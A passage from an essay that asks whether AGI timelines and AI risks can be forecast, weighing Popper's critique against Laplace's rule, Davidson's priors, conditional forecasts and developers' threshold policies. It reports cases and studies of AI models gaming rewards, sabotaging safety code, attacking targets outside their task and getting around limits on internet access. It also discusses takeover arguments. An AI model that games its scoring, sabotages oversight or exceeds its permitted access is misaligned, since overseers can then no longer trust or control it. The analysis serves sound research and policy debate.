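AGI is harder, because there is no record of how often people have built it. Laplace, whose all-knowing intellect Popper argued against, also proposed a rule for estimating the chance of an event from a simple record of when it did and didn't happen. Applied to AGI, it assumes that researchers have the same unknown chance of success every year, and that before they start, every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n years of failure, the chance that they will fail again next year is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that they will fail for m more years is

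(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

because nearly everything cancels. The chance that they will succeed at some point in those m years is therefore

m/(n + m + 1)

Researchers usually date the start of AI as a field to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By 2026 that makes 70 years without AGI, so the chance of getting it in the next ten is 10/81, or about 12 percent. But a forecaster might prefer to count from 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and companies started to invest heavily in the approach behind today's systems. Counting from then gives only 14 years without AGI, and the chance rises to 10/25, or 40 percent.

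Both forecasters use the same rule and the same fact, that nobody has built AGI yet, but they disagree about which years count as attempts. This is an example of the reference-class problem. A reference class is the group of past cases with which a forecaster compares a new one, and most cases belong to several groups with different records. For example, a smoker who runs marathons belongs to two groups, and an insurer who looked only at smokers would set a very different price from one who looked only at marathon runners.

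The rule also ignores why the past events happened. Bertrand Russell described a chicken whose owner feeds it every day until he wrings its neck. After 100 days of food, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 101/102 that the chicken will be fed tomorrow, but anyone who knows why people keep chickens would be less sure. Laplace recognized this problem in his own example, the sunrise. He wrote that someone who understands the solar system should be far more confident that the sun will rise tomorrow than the rule implies.

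### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded work on AI risk. He wanted a reasonable prior, meaning a probability to start from before looking at detailed evidence. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only once a year how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had built AGI. (By AGI he means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.)

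Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that Davidson's basic model keeps Laplace's assumption that each calendar year is a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. His main objection to Laplace's rule is that it gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year. Someone using the rule in 1956 would have put the probability of AGI within ten years at 91 percent, or 99 percent if they had counted in months, though ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly.

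Davidson replaces the 50 percent with a much smaller first-year chance, 1/N. In his simplest version the formula becomes

m/(N + n + m − 1)

which is Laplace's rule again when N = 2. It gives these chances of AGI in the ten years after 2026:

| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
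| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The starting date hardly matters once the first-year chance is low, because a forecaster who expected a long wait learns little from a few decades of failure. But now nearly everything depends on the first-year chance. Davidson estimates it from several reference classes:

- **Technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. He suggests 1/300 as a conservative estimate for AGI and 1/50 as an optimistic one.
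- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** If history contains two of these, the chance should be below 1/130.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** These give about 1/170, from the best data but for the least similar problem.

He calls all of these arguments fairly weak. He prefers a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best single guess.

Davidson then tries defining a trial as a certain percentage increase in research effort or computing power, instead of a year. Both have been growing quickly, so a decade contains many more trials. With middling assumptions, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, as estimated from 2020, rises from 4 percent using calendar years to 8 percent using research effort and 15 percent using computing power. Davidson combines these approaches, allows some probability that AGI is impossible, and gets about 8 percent. Other choices he finds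 plausible give from 1 to 18 percent.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the method useless because there was no clear-cut first trial that could have had a sensible probability. That seems too harsh. We can ask how long ambitious projects usually take without believing that each year of research is literally a random trial, and Davidson argues that his results depend on the numbers he puts in, not on whether the trials are real. Those numbers are still judgements, and although he has usefully shown which ones matter most, he hasn't found a way to avoid them.

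His prior also leaves out everything people have learned from looking at AI systems, which he lists among its weaknesses. Anyone who thinks today's systems are close to AGI should assign a probability well above 8 percent. If Deutsch is right that progress in AI is no evidence of progress towards AGI, our probability should stay close to the prior or fall below it.

### What would show that the numbers carry information?

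Forecasters would accept a scored record. They check it for calibration, meaning that events given a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten. A forecaster could be calibrated by giving every event the same probability, equal to the overall rate at which the events happen, so he also has to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't.

A single event gives only weak evidence about a forecasting method. Suppose nobody has built AGI by the end of 2036. The forecaster who counted from 1956 gave that outcome 88 percent and the one who counted from 2012 gave it 60 percent, so the result would favour the first by only about 1.5 to 1. If somebody has built AGI by then, the result would favour the second by about 3.2 to 1. To learn whether either method works, we'd need to test it on many events.

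Masrani should accept this kind of evidence, since he says that people can measure how useful an assumption is. By that standard, forecasters who have shown some skill at predicting benchmark scores a year ahead are justified in giving probabilities for next year's scores. They have no comparable record to justify giving probabilities for AGI in 2050, let alone for the state of humanity in a million years.

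Deutsch told Walker that frequencies are a guide to probabilities only if we have a good explanation of the process behind them. Otherwise, he said, they are usually misleading, especially when something important depends on them. When Walker asked, Deutsch didn't know the work of Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for measuring how well people forecast. Russell's chicken is a good reason to want an explanation. But if forecasters kept giving well-calibrated and informative probabilities for events that depend on new knowledge, it would be hard to argue that such events have no usable probabilities just because nobody could explain the forecasters' success.

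Davidson's method could be tested in a similar way. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that the same prior should work for other technologies in the same reference classes, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. Researchers could list the technologies that scientists were seriously trying to build in 1960, give each a probability by Davidson's method, and count how many had arrived by 2020. They would have to make the list from documents of the time, because we tend to remember the projects that succeeded. Davidson admits that his own list of 11 has this problem, which he could only try to adjust for. If the count roughly matched the method's prediction, Masrani would have the data he asks for, although he could still object that AGI is unlike anything on the list.

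## Are conditional forecasts enough for judging AI risk?

A forecaster who can't defend a date or a probability for AGI may still be able to say what will happen if people build a certain kind of system in a certain way. Popper allowed conditional predictions like this, and he thought governments should base their policies on them.

### Typhoons and shelters

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper compares two predictions about typhoons. A meteorologist predicts that a typhoon is coming, so people can get out of its way but can't stop it. Popper calls this a prophecy. An engineer predicts that a shelter will survive a typhoon only if it has, for example, concrete buttresses on its north side. Popper calls this a technological prediction. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* says scientific predictions take the form "if you want A, do B", which anyone can test by doing B and seeing whether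 A happens.

Popper wanted social scientists to provide this kind of knowledge, which he called social technology, to people who reform institutions. Much of it would consist of warnings about what can't be done. Herzl Baruch quotes one such warning, that nobody can raise workers' real income without increasing productivity.

A reformer would use this knowledge to change one institution at a time, for example by introducing unemployment insurance, then watch for unwanted effects and adjust. Popper called this piecemeal social engineering and contrasted it with utopian planning, which tries to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. *Karl Popper: Political Philosophy*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that someone who changes many institutions at once can't tell which change caused which result, and has to improvise when things go wrong. According to the Stanford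 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper also thought large-scale planning fails because planners can't allow for what people will learn later. A piecemeal reformer doesn't need to allow for this, because he expects to revise his plan.

It isn't always clear which reforms are piecemeal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when Popper wrote his two books against historicism, he counted at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, although most readers today would call them utopian. Cornelissen (2014) argues in *Politics between philosophy and polemics* that the distinction between piecemeal and utopian reform is hard to maintain if reason can judge only means, since people also have to choose between ends. This seems right, and it matters for AI because an engineer may be able to tell us how much a safeguard reduces a risk, but not how much risk we should accept.

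Popper's method of trial and error has a more serious problem with the worst AI risks, because it works only if people survive their errors and can correct them. Nobody could reverse human extinction the way a parliament can repeal a bad insurance scheme. So anyone who wants to learn about that risk by experiment has to study smaller failures.

### Daniel's question

Max Daniel asked why longtermists can't make do with conditional predictions. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* replies mainly that longtermists have only trends, whereas climate scientists have laws. That doesn't fully answer the question, because a conditional claim about AI need not extend a trend.

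Whether conditional predictions are enough depends on how longtermists want to use them. Masrani reproduces six scenarios from a revised version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper. Each multiplies a number of centuries by the number of lives per century. If humanity stays on Earth for 10⁴ centuries with 10¹⁰ lives in each, there will be 10¹⁴ future lives. If digital minds fill the Milky Way, there will be 10⁴⁵. Masrani says this makes the same mistake six times instead of once, by extending a trend forever. That seems unfair if we read the scenarios as conditional, since the multiplication is correct.

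But a longtermist who wants to compare a donation to AI safety with a donation for malaria nets also needs to know how likely each scenario is. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of the Milky Way scenario contributes 10³⁶ expected lives, 10²² times as many as the Earth scenario would if it were certain. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on how likely the condition is, and a conditional prediction doesn't include that probability. Daniel's suggestion works much better for someone who wants to know how to train a model safely.

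### Rewriting a forecast

Suppose a forecaster predicts that by the end of 2028, AI systems will complete software tasks that take a skilled person a month. We can make this forecast conditional in four steps.

1. **Say what would count.** A month is about 167 working hours. Let "complete" mean succeeding half the time on tasks like those METR uses to measure time horizons.
2. **Make the trend a condition.** Getting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025 to 167 hours takes about five doublings. If the horizon doubles every 196 days, it will reach a month in July 2028.
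3. **Replace the trend with its causes.** AI systems will reach that horizon if companies keep increasing computing power, if researchers keep finding better training methods at about the recent rate, if developers have enough long tasks to train on, and if no government or disaster stops the work.
4. **Remove the condition about future discoveries.** If a company trains a model with methods known in October 2026, using a hundred times as much computing power as the largest training runs so far, the model will complete month-long software tasks half the time.

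The result of step 2 follows by arithmetic, so it could be false only if the forecaster had miscalculated, and we learn almost nothing about the world from it. Daniel's example of a conditional forecast, about how much computing power we could buy if Moore's law continued, has the same weakness. The engineer's prediction is different because the shelter could fall down even with its buttresses.

Step 3 gives a real claim about what drives progress, but one of its conditions is about how fast researchers will make discoveries. Step 4 drops that condition, which leaves a technological prediction in Popper's sense. A company could test it by training the model, and it might turn out to be false. (The factor of a hundred is only an illustration. A forecaster would have to defend some particular number.)

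The final version no longer gives a date or claims that AI will complete month-long tasks. Nobody might pay for such a large training run, or somebody might get there sooner with a new method, and neither outcome would contradict it. A software company deciding how many programmers to hire for 2028 would learn little from this version.

The remaining claim is that known methods are enough for a particular ability, which is close to what critical rationalists and AI forecasters disagree about. If the company trained the model and it failed at longer tasks, we'd have some evidence that those tasks require new ideas. The failure of the original forecast wouldn't be evidence of this, since that forecast could fail for many reasons that have nothing to do with ideas.

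### Risks in conditional form

Some of the most alarming claims about AI are already conditional. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with roughly today's understanding of AI. They don't claim to know when anyone will build it, so Popper's objection to prophecy doesn't apply to the form of their claim.

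Nobody can test the forecast "if B, then A" by doing B and seeing whether A happens, because if the forecast is right, nobody will survive to record the result. Its proponents have to argue from a theory of how training goes wrong, and we can ask what that theory implies about less dangerous systems.

Part of the theory is that training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour the developers didn't want. This suggests a conditional claim that researchers can test. If a developer trains a model by reinforcement learning, and the program that scores its work has a flaw the model can find, the model will often exploit the flaw instead of doing the task.

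METR reported evidence of this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 percent of its runs on the research tasks in RE-Bench, but in less than 1 percent of runs on a larger set of mostly software tasks. METR thought one reason for the difference was that the whole scoring program was visible to the model on the research tasks. Since METR didn't train o3, its results are better evidence of when the model cheats than of which part of the model's training made it do so.

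In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those methods worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as trying to sabotage code for AI safety research in 12 percent of trials. The team controlled the training, so this is fairly direct evidence that one kind of training can cause a wider failure. It's weaker evidence about how often ordinary training does so, because the team had told the model how to cheat.

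In another test, the UK's AI Security Institute gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra hacking tasks in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous requests switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2 percent of runs the model attacked targets outside its task by tampering with software they relied on, though nobody had asked it to. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3 percent of runs. This should worry a developer who expects more capable models to stay within their limits more reliably, although the two models may also differ in how OpenAI trained them.

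This evidence supports the claim that present training methods produce models that break rules to reach their goals, but it doesn't establish that a superintelligence would kill everyone. To establish that, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that the failure will persist in much more capable systems and that people won't be able to contain it. Researchers can partly test both claims as models improve, but only on models that people can still control.

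### Policies that need no date

Developers can also make rules that apply when a model reaches a certain level of ability. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, called these "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must delay it until certain safeguards are in place. The developer has to test for the ability but doesn't have to predict when it will arrive.

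OpenAI's version is its Preparedness Framework, which defines "High" and "Critical" levels for several kinds of danger. Under the April 2025 text, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The framework requires safeguards before a High model is released, and during development as well for a Critical one.

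On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at that level. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, only a small group of testers would get Astra's full abilities.

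The rule led OpenAI to restrict Astra when the model reached the Critical level in September 2026, and nobody at the company needed to know in 2025 that this would happen. But OpenAI itself judged whether Astra had crossed the threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough, so an outsider who accepts the rule may still doubt that the company applied it correctly.

A threshold policy is also a promise, which a developer can change without learning anything new about the danger. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped this pledge from the version of its safety policy that took effect in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for this change is that one company's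 pause may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But a company is least likely to have a significant lead when several are racing each other, which is when people worried about AI would most want somebody to pause.

Threshold policies don't entirely remove the need for forecasts either, because safeguards take time to build. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, and reached Critical about seven months later. If the safeguards for a Critical model take a year to build, a company moving at that pace that starts when it reaches High will have to hold the Critical model back for five months or release it without them. So it needs to know roughly what its models will be able to do a year from now. That is much easier than forecasting AGI, and forecasters have shown some skill over about that length of time.

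### Conditions nobody can foresee

Popper's followers can object that the conditions may depend on new knowledge. In 1890 no doctor could have warned that people who used X-rays without protection would get burned. By the end of 1896, a year after Röntgen's discovery, doctors had seen such burns and could warn of them. In the same way, a claim such as "if somebody builds AGI, it will resist being switched off" is hard to support if AGI depends on ideas that nobody has had yet.

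This objection holds against conditional forecasts about inventions that people can't describe well enough to draw conclusions from. It also exposes a gap in threshold policies, since a company can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of. It doesn't hold against claims about models trained with known methods, such as the claim about cheating.

A defence that nobody has invented yet could also make a conditional forecast false. For example, when MacDiarmid and colleagues added a few words to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour went away. This result would have disproved a forecast that a model which learns to cheat will always become much worse in other ways.

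The forecaster can avoid this by limiting the claim to the defences people have now, as Yudkowsky and Soares do when they specify today's understanding of AI. Later inventions can't falsify the limited claim, but they can make it irrelevant. The warning may also lead somebody to invent or use the defence. In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers would fail in 2000 if nobody fixed software that stored years as two digits. Organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. That didn't refute the warning, because its condition no longer held. But countries that did much less also had few serious problems, which suggests that some of the warnings were exaggerated.

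So the objection holds against conditional forecasts about the distant future that ignore new defences. It is much weaker for forecasts over a period too short for people to invent a defence and get everyone to use it. New knowledge may help attackers too, so we can't assume that a forecast of harm is too pessimistic because it ignores new knowledge.

The objection about priorities seems the strongest. Popper's engineer can explain how to build a shelter that survives typhoons, but nobody should build one in Vienna, which has no typhoons. Likewise, a government deciding how much to spend on an AI risk needs a view on whether anybody will build a certain system, as well as knowledge of what would happen if somebody did.

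To use a conditional forecast about an AI system, an official often needs only a rough estimate of the chance that somebody builds it. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage if somebody builds the system. On average, the safeguard is worth buying if that chance is above 1/50, or 2 percent, so an official who puts it at 10 percent and one who puts it at 60 percent should both buy it. If the safeguard costs $20 billion, the chance has to be above 40 percent, and the two officials will disagree. Conditional forecasts are therefore more useful for choosing cheap precautions than for deciding whether to stop a whole industry.

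Deutsch would probably object to giving any percentage here and say the officials should compare explanations of why somebody will or won't build the system. They could do that, but they would still be judging whether the condition is likely to hold.

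## Does the argument change when AI systems do the research?

Popper's proof covered machines as well as people, but his machines only made forecasts, and people made the discoveries to be forecast. AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI systems. If they do enough of it, the pace of AI progress will depend less on when people have ideas, and the systems may produce some ideas that no person would have had.

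### How much of the research AI systems do

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works entirely without people.

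Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models did the rating. The index also measures who carries out the work, not whether the work contains a new idea. If someone at Anthropic asked Claude to repeat a known experiment at twenty settings, Claude could lead the whole task without discovering anything. So Hall could accept the figure of 26 percent and still argue that AI systems can't make discoveries.

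Mathematics is more of a problem for him. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. One contains a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, for one class of geometric objects. OpenAI warned that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors. For the others, people still have to confirm that the statement the computer checked matches the one in the manuscript.

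A correct proof that mathematicians had looked for and not found is new knowledge by almost any definition. Hall could reply that people had already asked the questions, and that none of these proofs needed a radically new concept. Mathematicians can check the second point by reading the proofs.

The most detailed evidence on speed comes from METR, which spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, though it considers this very uncertain. If that is right, Anthropic's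 pace would have risen by about a fifth without AI's help.

METR cautions that the benchmarks may exaggerate the improvement because they contain tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the latest model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Outsiders can't check much of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

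People with access to the data disagree even about what has already happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Can the speed-up sustain itself?

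If AI speeds up AI research, the resulting systems might speed it up further, and so on. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that this explosion might not happen, because each improvement may make the next one harder to find.

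They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. Their model uses these quantities:

- A is the efficiency of the algorithms. It doubles when a given ability takes half as much computing power to train.
- Ȧ is the rate at which researchers and AI systems improve A.
- C is the capability of the AI systems.
- ε(Y, X) is an elasticity, the percentage by which Y rises when X rises by 1 percent and nothing else changes.

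Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term measures how past improvements directly affect the search for new ones. Economists have found that it is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. The product covers the new loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable systems that then find better algorithms. If the total is below 1, growth slows unless companies keep adding people and computers.

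In what they describe as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on Epoch's Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for the feedback loop between AI capabilities and research to sustain itself. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they put the actual figure at about 9 percent since coding agents arrived. The loop therefore doesn't yet seem strong enough, but they think it has been getting stronger and don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

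METR's later finding doesn't contradict this. Anthropic's progress could nearly double in speed with AI's help while it also kept adding computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen if the company stopped adding any.

### An easier rate and harder content

AI progress might therefore become easier to forecast. Although nobody can schedule a good idea, a company can order computer chips in advance and use them to run more AI researchers. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI systems fully take over their own improvement and only computing power limits the pace. Forecasters could then project the pace from chip orders and power stations, which companies plan years ahead.

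Luck also averages out over many researchers, as it does over many independent improvements. Anthropic has about 30,000 agents working at any one time, and if their successes were independent, the percentage variation in their average output would be only about 0.6 percent of a single agent's. But many of them are presumably copies of the same few models, so they may all fail to think of the same thing. With a correlation of ρ between any two agents, the factor for n agents is

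√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Even if ρ is only 0.1, the factor stays above about 32 percent however many agents the company runs. So if progress depends on one missing idea, adding copies of a system that can't produce that idea won't help.

Feedback also makes the predicted growth rate sensitive to small errors in the total elasticity. If the elasticity stays at 0.9, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency will have halved by the time algorithms are a thousand times as efficient as today, whereas if it stays at 1.1, the rate will have doubled. Nobody can measure the elasticity accurately enough to tell 0.9 from 1.1. A thousandfold improvement isn't far-fetched, since Cunningham and colleagues give a factor of 700 for one kind of training between 2019 and 2026.

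What happened at Anthropic fits this worry better than the hope. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up, so someone who projected the pace from training compute alone would have missed it. Compute for running agents and experiments might have been a better guide. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that existing evidence isn't good enough to forecast how automated AI research will develop.

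One could also infer that AI progress will become *harder* to forecast, because AI systems may find ideas that people would not. This wouldn't change the logic of the informal argument, which already rules out stating a radically new idea in advance. In practice, though, forecasters could lose their knowledge of which ideas are being tried. When Steinhardt listed the improvements that might raise the MATH score, he did well because he knew what other researchers were working on. He couldn't make such a list for a system that tries thousands of ideas no researcher has considered, inside a company that doesn't publish them.

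But AI systems may also get better at predicting research. The model that Wen and colleagues trained already picked the more successful of two ideas more often than human experts did, although it was choosing between ideas that had already been written down.

These two inferences are compatible, because the first is about the rate of progress and the second is about its content. A forecaster might know that AI systems will be ten times as efficient in two years without knowing anything about the methods behind the improvement. That would be enough to plan the electricity supply, but not to judge whether people could still understand or control the systems, which depends on those methods.

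### Foreseeing the winner but not the moves

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argue that nobody can reliably predict what a very intelligent AI system will do. They are concerned with how such a system would behave, not with when it will arrive. Their argument goes as follows:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty, because it has to weigh the reasons to find out which way they point.
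2. Any method for predicting whether an AI system will behave safely would have to be simpler than the system. A sufficiently intelligent system could run the method on itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance.
3. Therefore there can be no such method for a sufficiently intelligent system.

This argument resembles Popper's argument that a predictor can't obtain its own results before it produces them, and is more careful than an earlier one by Alfonseca and colleagues. They used Turing's result about whether programs stop to show that no program can decide, for every possible AI system, whether it is safe. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that, by the same reasoning, no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it works as a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators.

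Their own argument seems to confuse the whole result of a deliberation with one feature of it. A chess program that lists the legal moves and then chooses among them can't predict which move it will choose until it has done the calculation, but it can predict that the move will be legal. Likewise, a safety method only has to establish that the system won't do certain things. They could reply that nobody knows how to build a list of harmless actions into a trained neural network, and they do call built-in goals of the required kind a "technological fantasy". That may be true, but then the difficulty comes from how developers build AI systems today rather than from the nature of deliberation.

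Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that the argument doesn't rule out probabilistic predictions. People often predict their own decisions quite well, such as not having ice cream for dinner. They answer that when human survival is at stake, we should demand proof that the error is small. That's a reasonable standard for deciding whether to release a system, but a forecast can be informative without meeting it.

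In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky uses the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov to show what someone can predict about a more intelligent opponent. An ordinary player can't predict Kasparov's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as he does, just as anyone who could predict the invention of the wheel in detail would already have invented it. But the ordinary player can be almost certain that Kasparov will win.

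Chess ratings even put a number on it. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a point, is

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A 400-point lead gives an expected score of 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives 0.99. The prediction gets more certain as the skill gap grows, even though the weaker player understands less of what the stronger one is doing. So the essay's suggestion of a general trade-off between intelligence and predictability is wrong, at least for outcomes.

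Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a version of this reply that uses the Go-playing program AlphaGo. They agree that nobody needs to predict AlphaGo's next move if they know its goal is to win, but object that developers don't know a trained system's goal until they can predict its behaviour. For example, a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze might have learned to seek the colour red, and might paint the floor red once someone gives it paint.

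This objection limits what the chess example can show. We know Kasparov will win because we know he wants to and the rules define winning. For a future AI system, we'd need evidence about its goals, and tests on present systems supply only some. The starting position matters too, since a strong program that starts without its queen can lose to a grandmaster. The example therefore supports a conditional forecast that we would probably lose if a far more capable AI system had aims incompatible with ours and enough resources to pursue them. It doesn't show whether those conditions will hold.

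### The Oedipus effect

Another difficulty is that a prediction can influence the event it predicts, which Popper calls the "Oedipus effect" in *The Poverty of Historicism*. The prediction can help to bring the event about. Oedipus's father abandoned him because of a prophecy that his son would kill him, so Oedipus grew up not knowing who his father was, and killed him when they met as strangers. A prediction can also help to prevent the event. If everyone hears that share prices will rise for three days and then fall, they will sell on the third day, and prices will fall a day early. Popper at first thought this effect distinguished the social sciences from the natural ones, but later decided that expectations play a similar role in biology.

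Some AI developers publish forecasts partly to change what happens. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that AI systems able to design their own successors were "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company also called for a verifiable way to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development worldwide. If governments had acted on this, they might have delayed the systems Anthropic was warning about.

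The pauses of the following months are a more doubtful example. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic halted some of its riskier training for several weeks. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, connects OpenAI's pause with the discovery that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In late September OpenAI paused more training. The Press Trust of India traced this to an agent that had got around limits on its internet access, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government sites. Both times OpenAI was reacting mainly to something its systems had already done, and it might have paused even if nobody had made a forecast.

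The calls to slow down were based more on forecasts. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", so that safety measures could catch up. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Ghaffary reports that Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax".

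So far these events have probably changed AI forecasts very little. If time horizons double every four months, stopping all progress for two weeks would make them about 8 percent shorter than they would otherwise have been, and METR's measurements have much larger errors than that. METR also found Anthropic moving at about twice its earlier pace in October, after its chief executive had called for a slowdown. Most of the period METR measured came before his essay, so this doesn't show that the call had no effect. But a long pause by every leading company would make most dated forecasts of AGI wrong.

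To allow for this, a forecaster has to predict how people will respond to the forecast. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a pollster can find a forecast that comes true once published, provided the response has no sudden jumps. Millions of voters respond fairly smoothly, because a slightly different forecast changes only a few minds. But the leaders of four or five AI companies either pause or don't, and one leader's decision may depend on another's, so there may be no dated forecast that would still be correct after they had all read it.

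A forecast can also speed up what it warns against. Investors who believe that AI will soon improve itself may fund the work that makes this possible. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic is about to sell shares to the public, in what could be the largest such sale ever.

Anthropic gave this kind of effect as a reason for redacting METR's report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that saying exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also mentioned commercial secrecy, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. A forecaster can avoid the Oedipus effect by keeping a forecast or its evidence secret, but then the public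 has no good way to tell a well-founded forecast from a prophecy.

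## Does the argument tell equally against confident optimism?

Critical rationalists mostly attack forecasts that powerful AI will come soon or do great harm. But if nobody can foresee a discovery, it is hard to see how anybody can rule one out. Popper's argument therefore seems to count just as much against someone who is sure that AGI is a century away, or that researchers will find good safeguards before anyone needs them.

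### The same premises, turned round

The argument against the confident sceptic starts from the critical rationalists' own premises:

1. Whether people build AGI by 2050 depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.
2. Nobody can foresee what these discoveries will be or when people will make them.
3. Therefore nobody can know that people will build AGI by 2050.
4. "People will not build AGI by 2050" is true exactly when "people will build AGI by 2050" is false, so its truth depends on the same discoveries.
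5. Therefore nobody can know that people will not build AGI by 2050.

Anyone who accepts statement 3 because of statements 1 and 2 must also accept statement 5. The same reasoning applies to the claim that researchers will learn to control AGI before anyone builds it, since that claim concerns two future discoveries and their order.

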